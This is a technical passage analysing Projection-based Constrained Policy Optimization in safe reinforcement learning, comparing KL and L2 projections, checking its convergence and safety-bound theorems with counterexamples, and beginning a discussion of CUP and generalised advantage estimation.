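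Shrinking the trust region does not stop the L2 update from losing reward. With $\delta=10^{-4}$, every change in the table's last three rows is a tenth as large, but the L2 update still reduces the linearised reward by 0.01.

When the policy starts on the boundary and the reward step crosses it, the linearised reward changes under KL projection by

$$\eta\left(g^{T}H^{-1}g-\frac{(a^{T}H^{-1}g)^2}{a^{T}H^{-1}a}\right).$$

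By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never negative. Under L2 projection the change is

$$\eta\left(g^{T}H^{-1}g-\frac{(g^{T}a)(a^{T}H^{-1}g)}{a^{T}a}\right),$$

which can have either sign. In the example it is $0.025\times(32-36)=-0.1$.

L2 projection works after a plain gradient step, as in projected gradient descent. In the example, subtracting from the plain gradient $(4,2)$ its part along $a$ leaves $(1,-1)$, which is the right direction. The loss comes from scaling the reward step by $H^{-1}$ and then projecting under a different matrix. The KL result holds for any positive definite matrix that both steps share, so it still holds with a damped $H$ if both steps use the damped matrix. Yang and colleagues reused the Fisher matrix from the reward step in the projection, which also keeps the two steps consistent.

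### What Theorem 4.1 covers

Yang and colleagues analyse both projections in Theorem 4.1 of the PCPO paper. They minimise the negative of the reward, but the version below reverses the signs so that $J$ is the reward and $g$ is its gradient. They assume that the constraint set is closed and convex and that $J$ is twice continuously differentiable and $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved.

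With KL projection, according to the theorem, PCPO converges to a stationary point inside the constraint set or on its boundary. On the boundary, $g=\alpha a$ for some $\alpha\ge0$. Each update, with $\Delta$ for the change in parameters, satisfies

$$J(\theta_{k+1})\ \ge\ J(\theta_k)+\frac1\eta\,\Delta^{T}H\Delta-\frac L2\,\Delta^{T}\Delta.$$

With L2 projection, PCPO again converges to a stationary point inside the set or on its boundary, but the boundary condition becomes $H^{-1}g=\alpha a$. If the largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}(H)$ is at most 1, each update satisfies

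$$J(\theta_{k+1})\ \ge\ J(\theta_k)+\Big(\frac1\eta-\frac L2\Big)\Delta^{T}\Delta.$$

The singular values of $H$ are the same as its eigenvalues, because $H$ is symmetric and positive definite.

Yang and colleagues use these bounds to derive conditions under which the reward improves. For KL projection the condition is $\sigma_{\min}(H)>L\eta/2$. For L2 projection it is $\eta<2/L$, which they say implies

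$$\frac{\sigma_{\max}(H)}{\sigma_{\min}(H)}<\frac{2\|g\|_2^2}{L^2\delta}.$$

They suggest that a designer could watch the singular values during training and choose the projection accordingly.

The theorem uses the word "converges", but its proof only identifies the points that the update leaves unchanged and bounds how much the reward can change in one update. It doesn't show that repeated updates approach such a point, and it gives no rate of convergence to the optimum. The bounds also assume exact gradients, a fixed convex constraint set and a current policy that already satisfies the constraint, whereas PCPO estimates its gradients from samples and constructs a new half-space at every update.

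The claim about stationary points inside the constraint set has another problem, because PCPO's reward step always ends on the edge of the trust region, however small the gradient is. The policy therefore cannot settle at an interior maximum. With a single parameter, $J=-\tfrac12\theta^2$, $H=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, every step has length 0.141. Starting from $\theta=0.05$, the updates alternate between $-0.091$ and $0.05$ forever. This is consistent with the KL bound, because $\eta$ grows as the gradient shrinks and the condition on $\sigma_{\min}(H)$ eventually fails. Shrinking $\delta$ over time, or using a line search that checks the reward, would let the policy settle.

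Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, give a finite-time convergence guarantee for SPACE, which extends PCPO by adding a projection towards a baseline policy, for example one learned from a human driver. The guarantee is for convergence to approximate stationary points in a simplified problem with compact convex constraint sets. Under KL projection, these are points from which no move to another allowed point improves the linearised objective by more than a small $\epsilon$. The analysis also distinguishes the stationary points under KL projection from those under L2 projection.

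### Where the two updates stop

The usual first-order condition for a constrained maximum on the boundary is $g=\alpha a$ with $\alpha\ge0$. The reward gradient then points straight out of the constraint set, so no direction along the boundary raises the reward. The update with KL projection stops exactly where this condition holds, but with L2 projection it stops where $g=\alpha Ha$, which differs unless $a$ is an eigenvector of $H$.

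The following example, which is not in the PCPO paper, shows the difference. It uses $H$, $a$, $\delta$ and $b$ from the worked example, but with $g=(1,\tfrac14)$. Then $H^{-1}g=(1,1)$, which is parallel to $a$. The reward step is $(0.126,\,0.126)$, and L2 projection subtracts all of it, so the policy doesn't move. Yet moving by $t(1,-1)$ for $t>0$ would keep the linearised cost constant and raise the linearised reward by $0.75t$. From the same point, the KL update moves by $(0.076,\,-0.076)$ and raises the linearised reward by about 0.057.

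L2 projection can also leave a true optimum. Suppose the reward is

$$J(\theta)=-\tfrac12(\theta_1-3)^2-\tfrac12(\theta_2-3)^2$$

and the constraint is $\theta_1+\theta_2\le0$, with the same $H$ and $\delta$. The best allowed point is $(0,0)$, where $J=-9$ and $g=(3,3)$. KL projection stops there. The first L2 update from $(0,0)$ goes to about $(-0.095,\,0.095)$, and later ones continue along the boundary towards $(-1.8,\,1.8)$, where $g=(4.8,\,1.2)$ and $J=-12.24$. The reward falls at every update, and no update violates the constraint.

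In the worked example, where $g = (g_1, g_2)$, the L2 update loses linearised reward exactly when $g_1 > 0$ and $g_2/g_1$ lies between $\tfrac14$ and 1. The L2 update is zero at a ratio of $\tfrac14$, and the KL update is zero at 1. The original gradient $(4,2)$ has a ratio of $\tfrac12$, which is inside this range. At a ratio of 0.1 or 2, the L2 update would gain reward. The range widens as $H$ becomes less well conditioned. With $\tfrac1{100}$ in place of $\tfrac14$, it runs from 0.01 to 1.

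### The L2 reward bound fails

The worked example meets all the conditions of the L2 bound. The largest singular value of $H$ is 1, the half-space is closed and convex, and the current policy is on its boundary. If the reward is linear, $L$ can be as small as we like. With $L=0$, the bound guarantees that the reward rises by at least $\Delta^{T}\Delta/\eta=0.005/0.025=0.2$, but it falls by 0.1. The quadratic example above is another counterexample, with $L=1$ and $\eta$ between 0.021 and 0.026, well below $2/L$.

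The error is in one step of the proof. For a convex set, the line from the projected point to the original point makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from the projected point to any other point of the set. The current policy is in the set, so for KL projection this gives

$$g^{T}\Delta\ \ge\ \frac1\eta\,\Delta^{T}H\Delta,$$

and $L$-smoothness then gives the KL bound. (In the example, both sides equal 0.08.) For L2 projection the same argument gives

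$$g^{T}H^{-1}\Delta\ \ge\ \frac1\eta\,\Delta^{T}\Delta.$$

This is correct too, and here both sides equal 0.2. But the left side contains $H^{-1}$, so it isn't the change in linearised reward. Yang and colleagues then replace $g^{T}H^{-1}\Delta$ with $g^{T}\Delta$, which is $-0.1$.

They justify the replacement by writing $H^{-1}$ in terms of its singular values $\sigma_i$ and singular vectors $u_i$. The correct expansion is

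$$g^{T}H^{-1}\Delta=\sum_i\frac1{\sigma_i}\,(g^{T}u_i)(u_i^{T}\Delta),$$

but their derivation drops the factors $u_iu_i^{T}$ and leaves $\sum_i g^{T}\Delta/\sigma_i$. In the example, the correct sum is $-0.2+4\times0.1=0.2$. The first parameter contributes a loss and the second a gain, and $H^{-1}$ multiplies the gain by 4. Without that factor, the loss is larger. OmniSafe's documentation, which reproduces the proof by Yang and colleagues, contains the same step.

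The condition $\sigma_{\max}(H)\le1$ doesn't justify the replacement even with one parameter, where there are no singular vectors to drop. For example, if $H=\tfrac14$, $g=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, and the constraint is far away, the update has length 0.283 and raises a linear reward by 0.283, but the bound implies a rise of at least 1.13. In one dimension, the bound holds only if $H\ge1$.

The proof of the limit on the condition number also mistakenly equates the largest singular value of $H^{-1}$ with the smallest singular value of $H$ instead of its reciprocal. Once this is corrected, $\eta<2/L$ gives an upper limit on $\sigma_{\min}(H)$ but does not limit the condition number. For $H=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.001)$, $g=(1,1)$, $L=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the step size is about 0.0045, far below $2/L=2$, but the condition number is 1,000, above the supposed limit of 400. The suggestion to choose a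 projection by watching singular values therefore has some support for KL projection but none for L2 projection.

### Newton steps followed by Euclidean projection

Optimisation researchers knew about this problem long before PCPO. Bertsekas (1982), in *Projected Newton Methods for Optimization Problems with Simple Constraints*, considers minimising a function of nonnegative variables. His basic iteration multiplies the gradient by a positive definite matrix, as Newton's method does, takes a step and sets any negative variables to zero, which is L2 projection onto the allowed set. He points out that with an arbitrary positive definite matrix, there may be no step size that reduces the function.

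Bertsekas's remedy is to restrict the matrix. If a variable is at zero and the gradient step would push it below zero, the off-diagonal entries in that variable's row and column must be zero. He proves that the iteration then stops only at points that satisfy the first-order optimality condition, and that at any other point a small enough step reduces the function.

For PCPO's single half-space, the corresponding condition is that $a$ is an eigenvector of $H$. Then $H^{-1}a$ is parallel to $a$ and the two projections are identical. In the worked example, $H^{-1}a=(1,4)$ and $a=(1,1)$, so the condition fails. Whenever it fails, the L2 update lowers the linearised reward for some reward gradients close to the direction of $a$. This happens even if the singular values of $H$ are nearly equal, so no bound on how far apart they are would make the theorem true.

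Bertsekas also describes a constrained version of Newton's method, which minimises a quadratic model of the function directly over the allowed set. PCPO with KL projection has this form. Its update maximises

$$g^{T}\Delta-\frac1{2\eta}\,\Delta^{T}H\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad b+a^{T}\Delta\le0,$$

with the Fisher matrix in place of the matrix of second derivatives. If the current policy satisfies the constraint, staying put is an allowed choice with a value of zero, so the best choice can't lower the linearised reward. No such single problem stands behind the L2 version in general. Bertsekas wanted to avoid the constrained Newton method because solving a quadratic program at every iteration is slow when there are many variables and constraints. PCPO has one linear constraint per projection and a closed-form solution, so this objection has little force.

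Before PCPO, *Projected Natural Actor-Critic* (Thomas, Dabney and colleagues) combined natural gradient steps, which also use $H^{-1}g$, with a known safe region of policies. According to a review published by NeurIPS, the method projects onto the valid parameters using the same metric as the gradient step rather than the Euclidean one. PCPO has to estimate its constraint set from cost data.

### The example in the PCPO supplement

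Yang and colleagues illustrate the different stationary points by maximising $5x_1^2-x_2^2$ subject to $x_1+x_2\le-1$. The reward has no upper limit on this set. They report that, starting from $(0.5,\,-2)$, KL projection converges to a local optimum, while L2 projection goes to infinity. They also list three points on the boundary where the KL update is zero: $(0.75,\,-1.75)$, $(0.25,\,-1.25)$ and $(-0.25,\,-0.75)$. They say L2 projection has no stationary points on the boundary.

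The printed formula doesn't produce these results. The reward gradient is $(10x_1,\,-2x_2)$, which is parallel to $a=(1,1)$ at only one of the three listed points, $(0.25,\,-1.25)$. That point satisfies the first-order condition but is not a local maximum, because the reward along the boundary is $4x_1^2-2x_1-1$, which has its minimum at $x_1=0.25$. KL updates that start near the point on the boundary move away from it. With small steps and a constant diagonal $H$, the KL path from $(0.5,\,-2)$ would reach the boundary at an $x_1$ above 0.5 and then follow it to infinity as well.

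The supplement does not give $H$, so the L2 claim is hard to check. If $H$ is diagonal, L2 projection has a stationary point on the boundary unless the first diagonal entry is at least five times the second. Perhaps the plotted example used a different function from the printed one. The two projections can still end at different policies, as the example is meant to show, and Yang and colleagues warn that L2 projection does not always find the better one.

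### KL and L2 in the PCPO experiments

Yang and colleagues compared the projections on six tasks, with five training runs per task. Circle is Achiam and colleagues' task of running in a circle without leaving a safe region. In Gather, a robot collects green apples and must limit how many red fruit it picks up. Circle and Gather each have one version with a simple point robot and one with a four-legged "ant". Grid is the traffic-light task from the previous section. In Bottleneck, the policy controls a group of autonomous vehicles where traffic merges, and human-driven cars must not move slowly for more than ten seconds.

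Overall, L2 projection satisfied the constraints better, but KL projection improved reward more steadily. With L2, the reward fluctuated in point Circle, ant Circle and ant Gather. L2's final reward was higher than KL's in ant Circle, at around iteration 2,250, and lower in point Gather.

L2's advantage on constraints did not extend to the two point-robot tasks, where its total violation over training was no lower than KL's. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the Fisher matrix is hard to estimate for policies with many parameters. Their training settings suggest that the amount of data also matters. Dividing the batch size by the episode length gives the approximate number of episodes used for each update.

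| Task | Episodes per update | L2 had less total violation than KL |
|---|---|---|
| Point Gather | 3,333 | No |
| Point Circle | 1,000 | No |
| Ant Circle | 200 | Yes |
| Ant Gather | 200 | Yes |
| Bottleneck | 50 | Yes |
| Grid | 25 | Yes |

L2 did better on every task with 200 episodes or fewer. The number of parameters alone does not explain which projection did better, because the point robot and Grid networks both have just under 3,000 parameters, judging by the sizes given in the paper. States within one episode resemble each other, so a few long episodes may give a poor estimate of $H$ even when they contain many time steps. However, the comparison covers only six tasks, and the tasks with fewer episodes also have larger state and action spaces.

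Yang and colleagues also ran harder versions of some tasks, with a cost limit of zero and a smaller safe area. With L2 projection, the cost varied a lot in point Circle, and training converged to a policy with poor reward in point Gather. Only KL projection satisfied the constraint with the highest reward. They attribute the poor L2 results to a correction that is badly aligned with the reward step. This explanation fits the calculations above, but the learning curves alone can't rule out other causes.

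### Why L2 can still do better in practice

Both projections move the policy to the same linearised constraint boundary, so L2 does not build in a larger safety margin than KL. If L2 violates the constraint less, this must be because errors affect the two corrections differently.

Sampling noise is one such error. Suppose $H=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ and the true cost gradient is $(1,0)$, so only the first parameter affects cost. A noisy batch gives the estimate $a=(1,\,0.1)$. KL projection corrects along $H^{-1}a=(1,10)$. Half of the predicted cost reduction then comes from the second parameter, so the true cost falls by only half the intended amount. L2 projection corrects along $a$ itself, and the true cost falls by 99 per cent of the intended amount.

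Noise in the cost gradient is usually smaller in directions that hardly affect behaviour, where its typical size is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$. The KL correction still magnifies this noise because $H^{-1}$ divides by $\sigma_i$. Errors in the estimate of $H$ have a similar effect, especially for small singular values, where a small absolute error changes $1/\sigma_i$ a lot.

L2 projection also does not need the conjugate gradient solver for its correction, so it avoids the solver errors that hurt KL projection on Grid. Stopping the solver too early can make KL projection lose as much reward as L2 projection does.

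The linear model of cost is a third source of error, and each projection has an advantage in dealing with it. The L2 correction is the shortest in parameter space, which helps if the cost curves sharply as the parameters change. With a condition number of 100, the KL correction can be up to five times as long. The KL correction changes the policy's behaviour least, which helps with errors from visiting new states. At the same condition number, the L2 correction can have up to 25 times the KL divergence of the KL correction. In the worked example, the L2 correction has a KL divergence of 0.0141, which is more than the trust region allows for the reward step.

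The reward that L2 projection gives up may also matter little for much of training. While the policy has enough slack for the reward step, the projection changes nothing, so no reward is lost. On the boundary, the L2 update still gains reward if the reward gradient has a large enough component along the boundary in the right direction. The loss becomes a problem when $g$ nearly aligns with $a$, as it does near a constrained optimum. A designer with few episodes per update and a badly conditioned $H$ might reasonably accept that loss for better control of cost. With a well-estimated $H$ and an accurate solver, KL projection is the better choice.

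## How much do PCPO's bounds on violation and reward guarantee?

Two theorems in the PCPO paper bound how much a single update can reduce reward and violate the constraint. Theorem 3.1 covers a policy that satisfies the constraint before the update, and Theorem 3.2 covers one that violates it. Both allow some violation, and they allow a great deal at the discount factors researchers usually choose. The violation bounds hold under the approximations in their proofs, but the reward bound in Theorem 3.2 is false.

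### The two theorems

Yang and colleagues prove both theorems for KL projection only. The bounds depend on how much the new policy's behaviour could matter in the worst state:

$$\epsilon_C=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,u)\big]\Big|,$$

with $\epsilon_R$ defined in the same way for reward. If the car is in state $s$, follows the new policy for one step and then goes back to the old one, its expected cost changes by at most $\epsilon_C$. If the two policies are identical, $\epsilon_C$ is zero.

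According to Theorem 3.1, if $\pi_k$ satisfies the constraint, then

$$J^R(\pi_{k+1})-J^R(\pi_k)\ \ge\ -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad J^C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ h+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Theorem 3.2 has the same two inequalities for a policy with violation $b>0$, except that $\delta+\kappa$ replaces $\delta$, where

$$\kappa=\frac{b^2}{2\,a^{T}H^{-1}a}.$$

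In the quadratic model, $\kappa$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the nearest point of the half-space, so it measures how far the policy has to move to get back within the limit. This again holds only if $a$ includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Without it, $\kappa$ would be 10,000 times too large at $\gamma=0.99$. Yang and colleagues include the factor when they restate PCPO's projection in the CUP paper.

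### Why the new policy stays close to the old one

The proofs first bound the distance between the old and new policies. If the old policy satisfies the constraint and the constraint set is convex, projection cannot increase the distance to it. KL divergence has a property similar to Pythagoras' theorem here:

$$\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k,\pi_{k+\frac12})\ \ge\ \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k,\pi_{k+1})+\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+1},\pi_{k+\frac12}).$$

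The left side is at most about $\delta$, because the reward step stays inside the trust region. Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so the new policy is also within about $\delta$ of the old one. In the worked example, the three divergences were 0.010, 0.001 and 0.009.

This argument fails when the old policy breaks the constraint, because that policy is then outside the set. Yang and colleagues therefore introduce a larger set, containing every policy whose surrogate cost is no higher than the old policy's cost. The old policy belongs to this set, so projecting the intermediate policy onto it gives a policy within $\delta$ of the old one. Moving from there to the real constraint set adds roughly $\kappa$.

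Suppose the policy in the worked example starts 0.1 above its limit. Projection onto the larger set gives $(0.04,\,-0.04)$, as before. The cost still has to fall by 0.1, which takes a further move of $(-0.02,\,-0.08)$ and leads to $(0.02,\,-0.12)$. The first move has a KL divergence of 0.001, and the second has $\kappa=0.01/10=0.001$. The total is 0.002, well below the guaranteed upper bound of $\delta+\kappa=0.011$.

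Yang and colleagues drop a cross term to add the two distances. In the quadratic model this is justified, because the first part runs along the boundary and the second meets it at a right angle under $H$, so the cross term is exactly zero. Their own reason is that the term is close to zero when $\delta$ is small, which is weak because the term can be about as large as the ones they keep.

### From distance to reward and cost

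The second half of the proof uses a result from the CPO paper. Achiam and colleagues showed that for any two policies

$$J^C(\pi')-J^C(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,u\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,u)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi',\pi)[s]\big].$$

The first term is the surrogate's estimate of the change, and the second bounds the error in that estimate. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities.

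The surrogate's error comes only from using the old policy's states. Changing one action can alter every later state, which gives one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of future steps that matter. The cost adds up over a similar number of steps, which gives a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation in terms of KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. By Jensen's inequality, the same bound holds for averages over states, so a policy with an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$ has an average total variation of at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Projection puts the surrogate cost at or below $h$, and adding the error term gives the cost bound in Theorem 3.1.

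The reward bound follows in the same way from a lower bound on the difference, provided that the surrogate reward has not fallen.

### How large the bounds are

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, Theorem 3.1 allows the cost to exceed the limit by about $140\,\epsilon_C$. Kakade and Langford's identity gives a tighter bound without a trust region. It expresses the change in cost as an average expected advantage divided by $1-\gamma$, so the change cannot exceed $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\epsilon_C$ here.

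| $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | Excess cost allowed by Theorem 3.1 | Excess cost allowed by the identity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $10^{-4}$ | $1.3\,\epsilon_C$ | $10\,\epsilon_C$ |
| 0.99 | $10^{-4}$ | $140\,\epsilon_C$ | $100\,\epsilon_C$ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$ | $100\,\epsilon_C$ |
| 0.995 | $10^{-4}$ | $563\,\epsilon_C$ | $200\,\epsilon_C$ |
| 0.999 | $10^{-4}$ | $14{,}100\,\epsilon_C$ | $1{,}000\,\epsilon_C$ |

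Yang and colleagues used the settings in the last two rows, so Theorem 3.1 gives a weaker guarantee than the identity in all their experiments. The theorem's guarantee is stronger only when $\delta$ is below $(1-\gamma)^2/(2\gamma^2)$, which is about $5\times10^{-5}$ at $\gamma=0.99$ and $5\times10^{-7}$ at $\gamma=0.999$.

The bounds are less extreme than the factors suggest, because $\epsilon_C$ also shrinks with the step. If the total variation is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, or 0.007, in every state, then $\epsilon_C$ is at most 0.014 times the largest cost advantage of any single action. In point Gather, where $\gamma$ is 0.995, that advantage might be about 1, for one extra red fruit. Theorem 3.1 then allows the cost to exceed the task's limit of 0.1 by about 8. The trust region limits only the average over states, so the total variation could be much larger in some states.

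A designer can't compute the bound in advance either, because $\epsilon_C$ depends on the new policy and on the worst state, which the recorded trips may not include. The worst case is tolerable for a small enough $\delta$, as Yang and colleagues conclude, but the factor falls only with the square root of $\delta$. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta$ would have to be about $5\times10^{-9}$ to bring the factor down to 1.

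The guarantee also covers only one update. If the new policy exceeds the limit, which Theorem 3.1 allows, the theorem does not apply to the next update.

### A tighter bound for long horizons

Dai and Gluzman (2021) point out in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* that TRPO and its variants perform best with discount factors close to 1, where the usual bound grows so large that it becomes useless. Their bound replaces one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with an ergodicity coefficient, which measures how strongly a change in policy can shift the long-run distribution of states. If the state distribution soon stops depending on the starting state, this coefficient stays moderate even as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

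For a system with two states, the coefficient is at most $1/(1-\gamma|\lambda_2|)$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second eigenvalue of the new policy's transition matrix. With $\lambda_2=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 1.98 instead of 100. Dai and Gluzman state their result for reward, but the same argument works for cost. PCPO's $140\,\epsilon_C$ would then become about $2.8\,\epsilon_C$.

This simple estimate grows in proportion to the number of states minus one, so it is of little help for a car with a continuous state. The coefficient itself may still be small, but to confirm that, the designer would have to know how quickly the system mixes under a policy that has never run. Their result suggests that PCPO can be much safer in a system that mixes quickly than Theorem 3.1 implies, but it doesn't give a usable number for most tasks.

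### Comparison with CPO's bounds

Achiam and colleagues had already proved the bounds in Theorem 3.1 for CPO, with the same constants. Their proof is simpler because CPO's joint problem includes the trust region as a constraint. The new policy is therefore within $\delta$ by construction, without a convex set or a projection argument.

CPO's cost bound also holds when the current policy exceeds the cost limit, as long as the joint problem has a solution. In the quadratic model, a solution exists exactly when $\kappa\le\delta$, which in the worked example means a violation of at most 0.316. In that range, CPO's bound is tighter than Theorem 3.2's because it uses $\delta$ instead of $\delta+\kappa$. When $\kappa>\delta$, CPO has to use its recovery step and its bound no longer applies, but Theorem 3.2 still does.

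Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would keep the true cost within the limit if the surrogates were exact and the starting policy satisfied the constraint. It adds the worst-case error to the surrogate cost and compares the sum with $h$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the added term is about $14{,}000\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. With a slack of 0.1 and $\epsilon_C=0.01$, a step that leaves the surrogate cost unchanged could have a KL divergence of at most $5\times10^{-7}$, about 200 times smaller than PCPO's $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues used a trust region instead because such steps would be too short in practice.

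To make up for the lost guarantee, "Constrained Policy Optimization" adds a safety margin through cost shaping, which means adding a second term to the cost. In the paper's experiments, this term was the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time. The paper reports that cost shaping almost completely compensated for CPO's approximation errors. Yang and colleagues did not use it for PCPO. It would be easy to add, and would probably improve safety more than the bound does.

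### What the proofs assume

The proof of the cost bound assumes a convex constraint set, which a neural network policy may not have, but losing convexity only weakens the bound. The old policy satisfies the constraint, so the projected policy is no further from the intermediate policy than the old one is. By the triangle inequality for total variation, the projected policy is then at most twice as far from the old policy as the proof allows. Without convexity, the factor of 140 therefore becomes 280, apart from the issue of argument order discussed below.

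PCPO's practical update projects onto a half-space of parameters, which is always convex. The new policy satisfies the linearised constraint, but any error in the linearisation adds to the cost bound. Suppose a logistic function of one parameter sets the probability that a car drives fast, which is currently 0.01, and driving fast has a cost of 1. A reward step with $\delta=10^{-4}$ can raise the surrogate cost by 7 per cent more than the linear model predicts. With $\delta=0.01$, the rise is more than twice the prediction. If the policy has just enough slack for the predicted rise, the projection makes no correction, and the surrogate cost exceeds the limit.

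The proof also swaps the arguments of the KL divergence. The reward step limits the divergence of the intermediate policy from the old one, but the projection inequality uses the divergence of the old policy from the intermediate one. Yang and colleagues reply that the two divergences are nearly equal for small steps.

This is usually true, but a policy that almost stops taking a rare action is an exception. If a car brakes with probability 0.01 and the new policy lowers this to 0.00001, the divergence is about 0.010 in one order and 0.059 in the other. With $\delta=10^{-4}$, the probability can only fall to about 0.0086, and the two orders differ by 5 per cent. An action with probability 0.0001 could still almost disappear, and the two orders would again differ by a factor of six. The policies in the PCPO experiments choose actions from normal distributions, for which the order makes no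 difference unless the variance changes. Using TRPO's order, with the old policy first, would remove the problem, because total variation is the same in both directions.

Finally, the theorems assume exact advantages and costs. In point Gather, an update uses about 3,333 episodes. If the robot picks up one red fruit in every ten episodes, the estimated cost has a standard error of about 0.005, which is small next to the limit of 0.1. Yang and colleagues also ran experiments with one per cent of the data, or 500 time steps per update. In point Gather that is 33 episodes, which raises the standard error to 0.05, half the limit. They report that reward and cost fluctuated more with so little data, but PCPO still did better than CPO on both.

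Neither theorem includes the error from estimating advantages and costs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis, also leaves out this error, and its bound likewise loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless $\delta$ shrinks.

### The reward bound fails after a violation

The proof of the reward bound omits the term for the change in surrogate reward, which is valid only if that change is not negative. Yang and colleagues use the same proof for Theorem 3.2, where the surrogate reward can fall.

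The following counterexample to the reward bound in Theorem 3.2 is not in the PCPO paper. Take a problem with one state and $\gamma=0$. One action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has a reward and cost of 0. The current policy takes the first action with probability 0.8, and the limit is $h=0.5$, so the violation is 0.3. The reward step raises this probability further. The projection then moves to the closest policy within the limit, which takes the first action with probability 0.5, so the expected reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5. But the theorem's bound contains the factor $\gamma$, which is zero, so according to the theorem the reward cannot fall.

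The failure also occurs when $\gamma$ is nonzero. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the probability starts at 0.501, and the limit is 50, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The update lowers the discounted reward by 0.1, from 50.1 to 50, but Theorem 3.2 allows a loss of at most 0.049.

With the settings that Yang and colleagues used in their experiments, the reward bound in Theorem 3.2 always holds, but only because it is so loose. By the identity, the reward never falls by more than $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is automatically true whenever it allows a larger loss than that. It can be false when it allows only a smaller loss.

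If the old policy is within the limit, KL projection cannot lower the linearised reward, because keeping the old policy is allowed, as the previous section showed. This result is exact, not just to first order, if the policy can take any action probabilities and the trust region limits the reward step. The reward step then multiplies each old action probability by an exponential function of the action's reward advantage and rescales the result. Projecting this policy by KL divergence is the same as choosing the allowed policy that maximises surrogate reward minus a multiple of the divergence from the old policy. The old policy scores zero on this objective, so the projected policy scores at least zero.

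When the policy starts above the limit, staying put is not allowed. If the projection is active, returning to the limit changes the linearised reward by

$$-b\,\frac{g^{T}H^{-1}a}{a^{T}H^{-1}a},$$

in addition to any gain along the boundary. (For the change in actual reward, $g$ must include the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ here.) In the worked example with $b=0.1$, returning to the limit costs 0.24 and the gain along the boundary is 0.08, so the linearised reward falls by 0.16. A smaller trust region reduces the gain but not the cost of returning.

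If a car gets more reward by driving recklessly, any method that stops it will lower its reward, so the loss is not a defect in PCPO. A correct version of the theorem would keep the change in surrogate reward as a separate term.

The cost bound in Theorem 3.2 holds without the missing term. The projection brings the surrogate cost down to the limit whatever happens to the reward, and $\delta+\kappa$ bounds the distance from the old policy, under the approximations above. In the one-state problem, the cost ends exactly at 0.5, which satisfies the bound.

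Later work repeats the reward claim. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, lists a lower bound on reward improvement among PCPO's properties without qualification. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2023) adapts CPO to average reward and cost per step, and its Theorem 3.6 gives a similar bound for policies that start above the limit. That bound uses the square of the largest violation in place of $\kappa$.

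A small change to the one-state problem tests PCPO's reward bound. Suppose there are two states, a fair coin decides the next one, and the policy uses the same action probabilities in both. With $\delta=0.25$, the trust region is just large enough to go from 0.8 to 0.5 in one update. The average reward then falls by 0.3, but the bound allows a fall of at most 0.247.

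## How does CUP project without second-order approximations?

Like PCPO, CUP takes a reward step and then projects, but it trains the policy network directly on the surrogates, using ordinary gradient steps and no Fisher matrix. In practice, it also learns one multiplier over many updates instead of computing it exactly as PCPO does, so the policy may still be well over or under the limit after any single update.

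In the CUP paper, Yang and colleagues argue that no theory bounds the error of the linear and quadratic approximations in CPO and PCPO, and that working with the inverse of the Fisher matrix takes a lot of computation for a large network.

The linear model of cost can be badly wrong even at $\delta=0.01$, so the complaint about approximation is fair. The complaint about computation is weaker, because conjugate gradients never form the inverse. With ten iterations per solve, PCPO with KL projection needs 20 products with $H$ per update. CUP is set to make ten passes through a batch of 5,000 time steps, or 20 if each of its two steps gets ten. A product with $H$ takes more computation than a gradient on the same data, but not by a large factor. CUP also stops before fully solving either of its problems, so it replaces the approximation error with an optimisation error.

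### Generalised advantage estimation

Both of CUP's steps need advantages, which CUP estimates with a standard technique called generalised advantage estimation (GAE). A second neural network learns an estimate $V(s)$ of the expected discounted reward from each state. The temporal-difference (TD) error,

$$e_t = R(s_t,u_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

is the amount by which one step went better than the network predicted. GAE adds up the TD errors from step $t$ onwards:

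$$\hat A_t=\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\,e_{t+\ell}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, unrelated to the multiplier in PCPO's formula, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later steps count. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate is a single TD error, so it is only as accurate as $V$. At $\lambda=1$ the later value terms cancel, leaving the discounted reward that the car collected on that trip, minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate ranks actions correctly on average even if $V$ is wrong, but it varies a lot from trip to trip.

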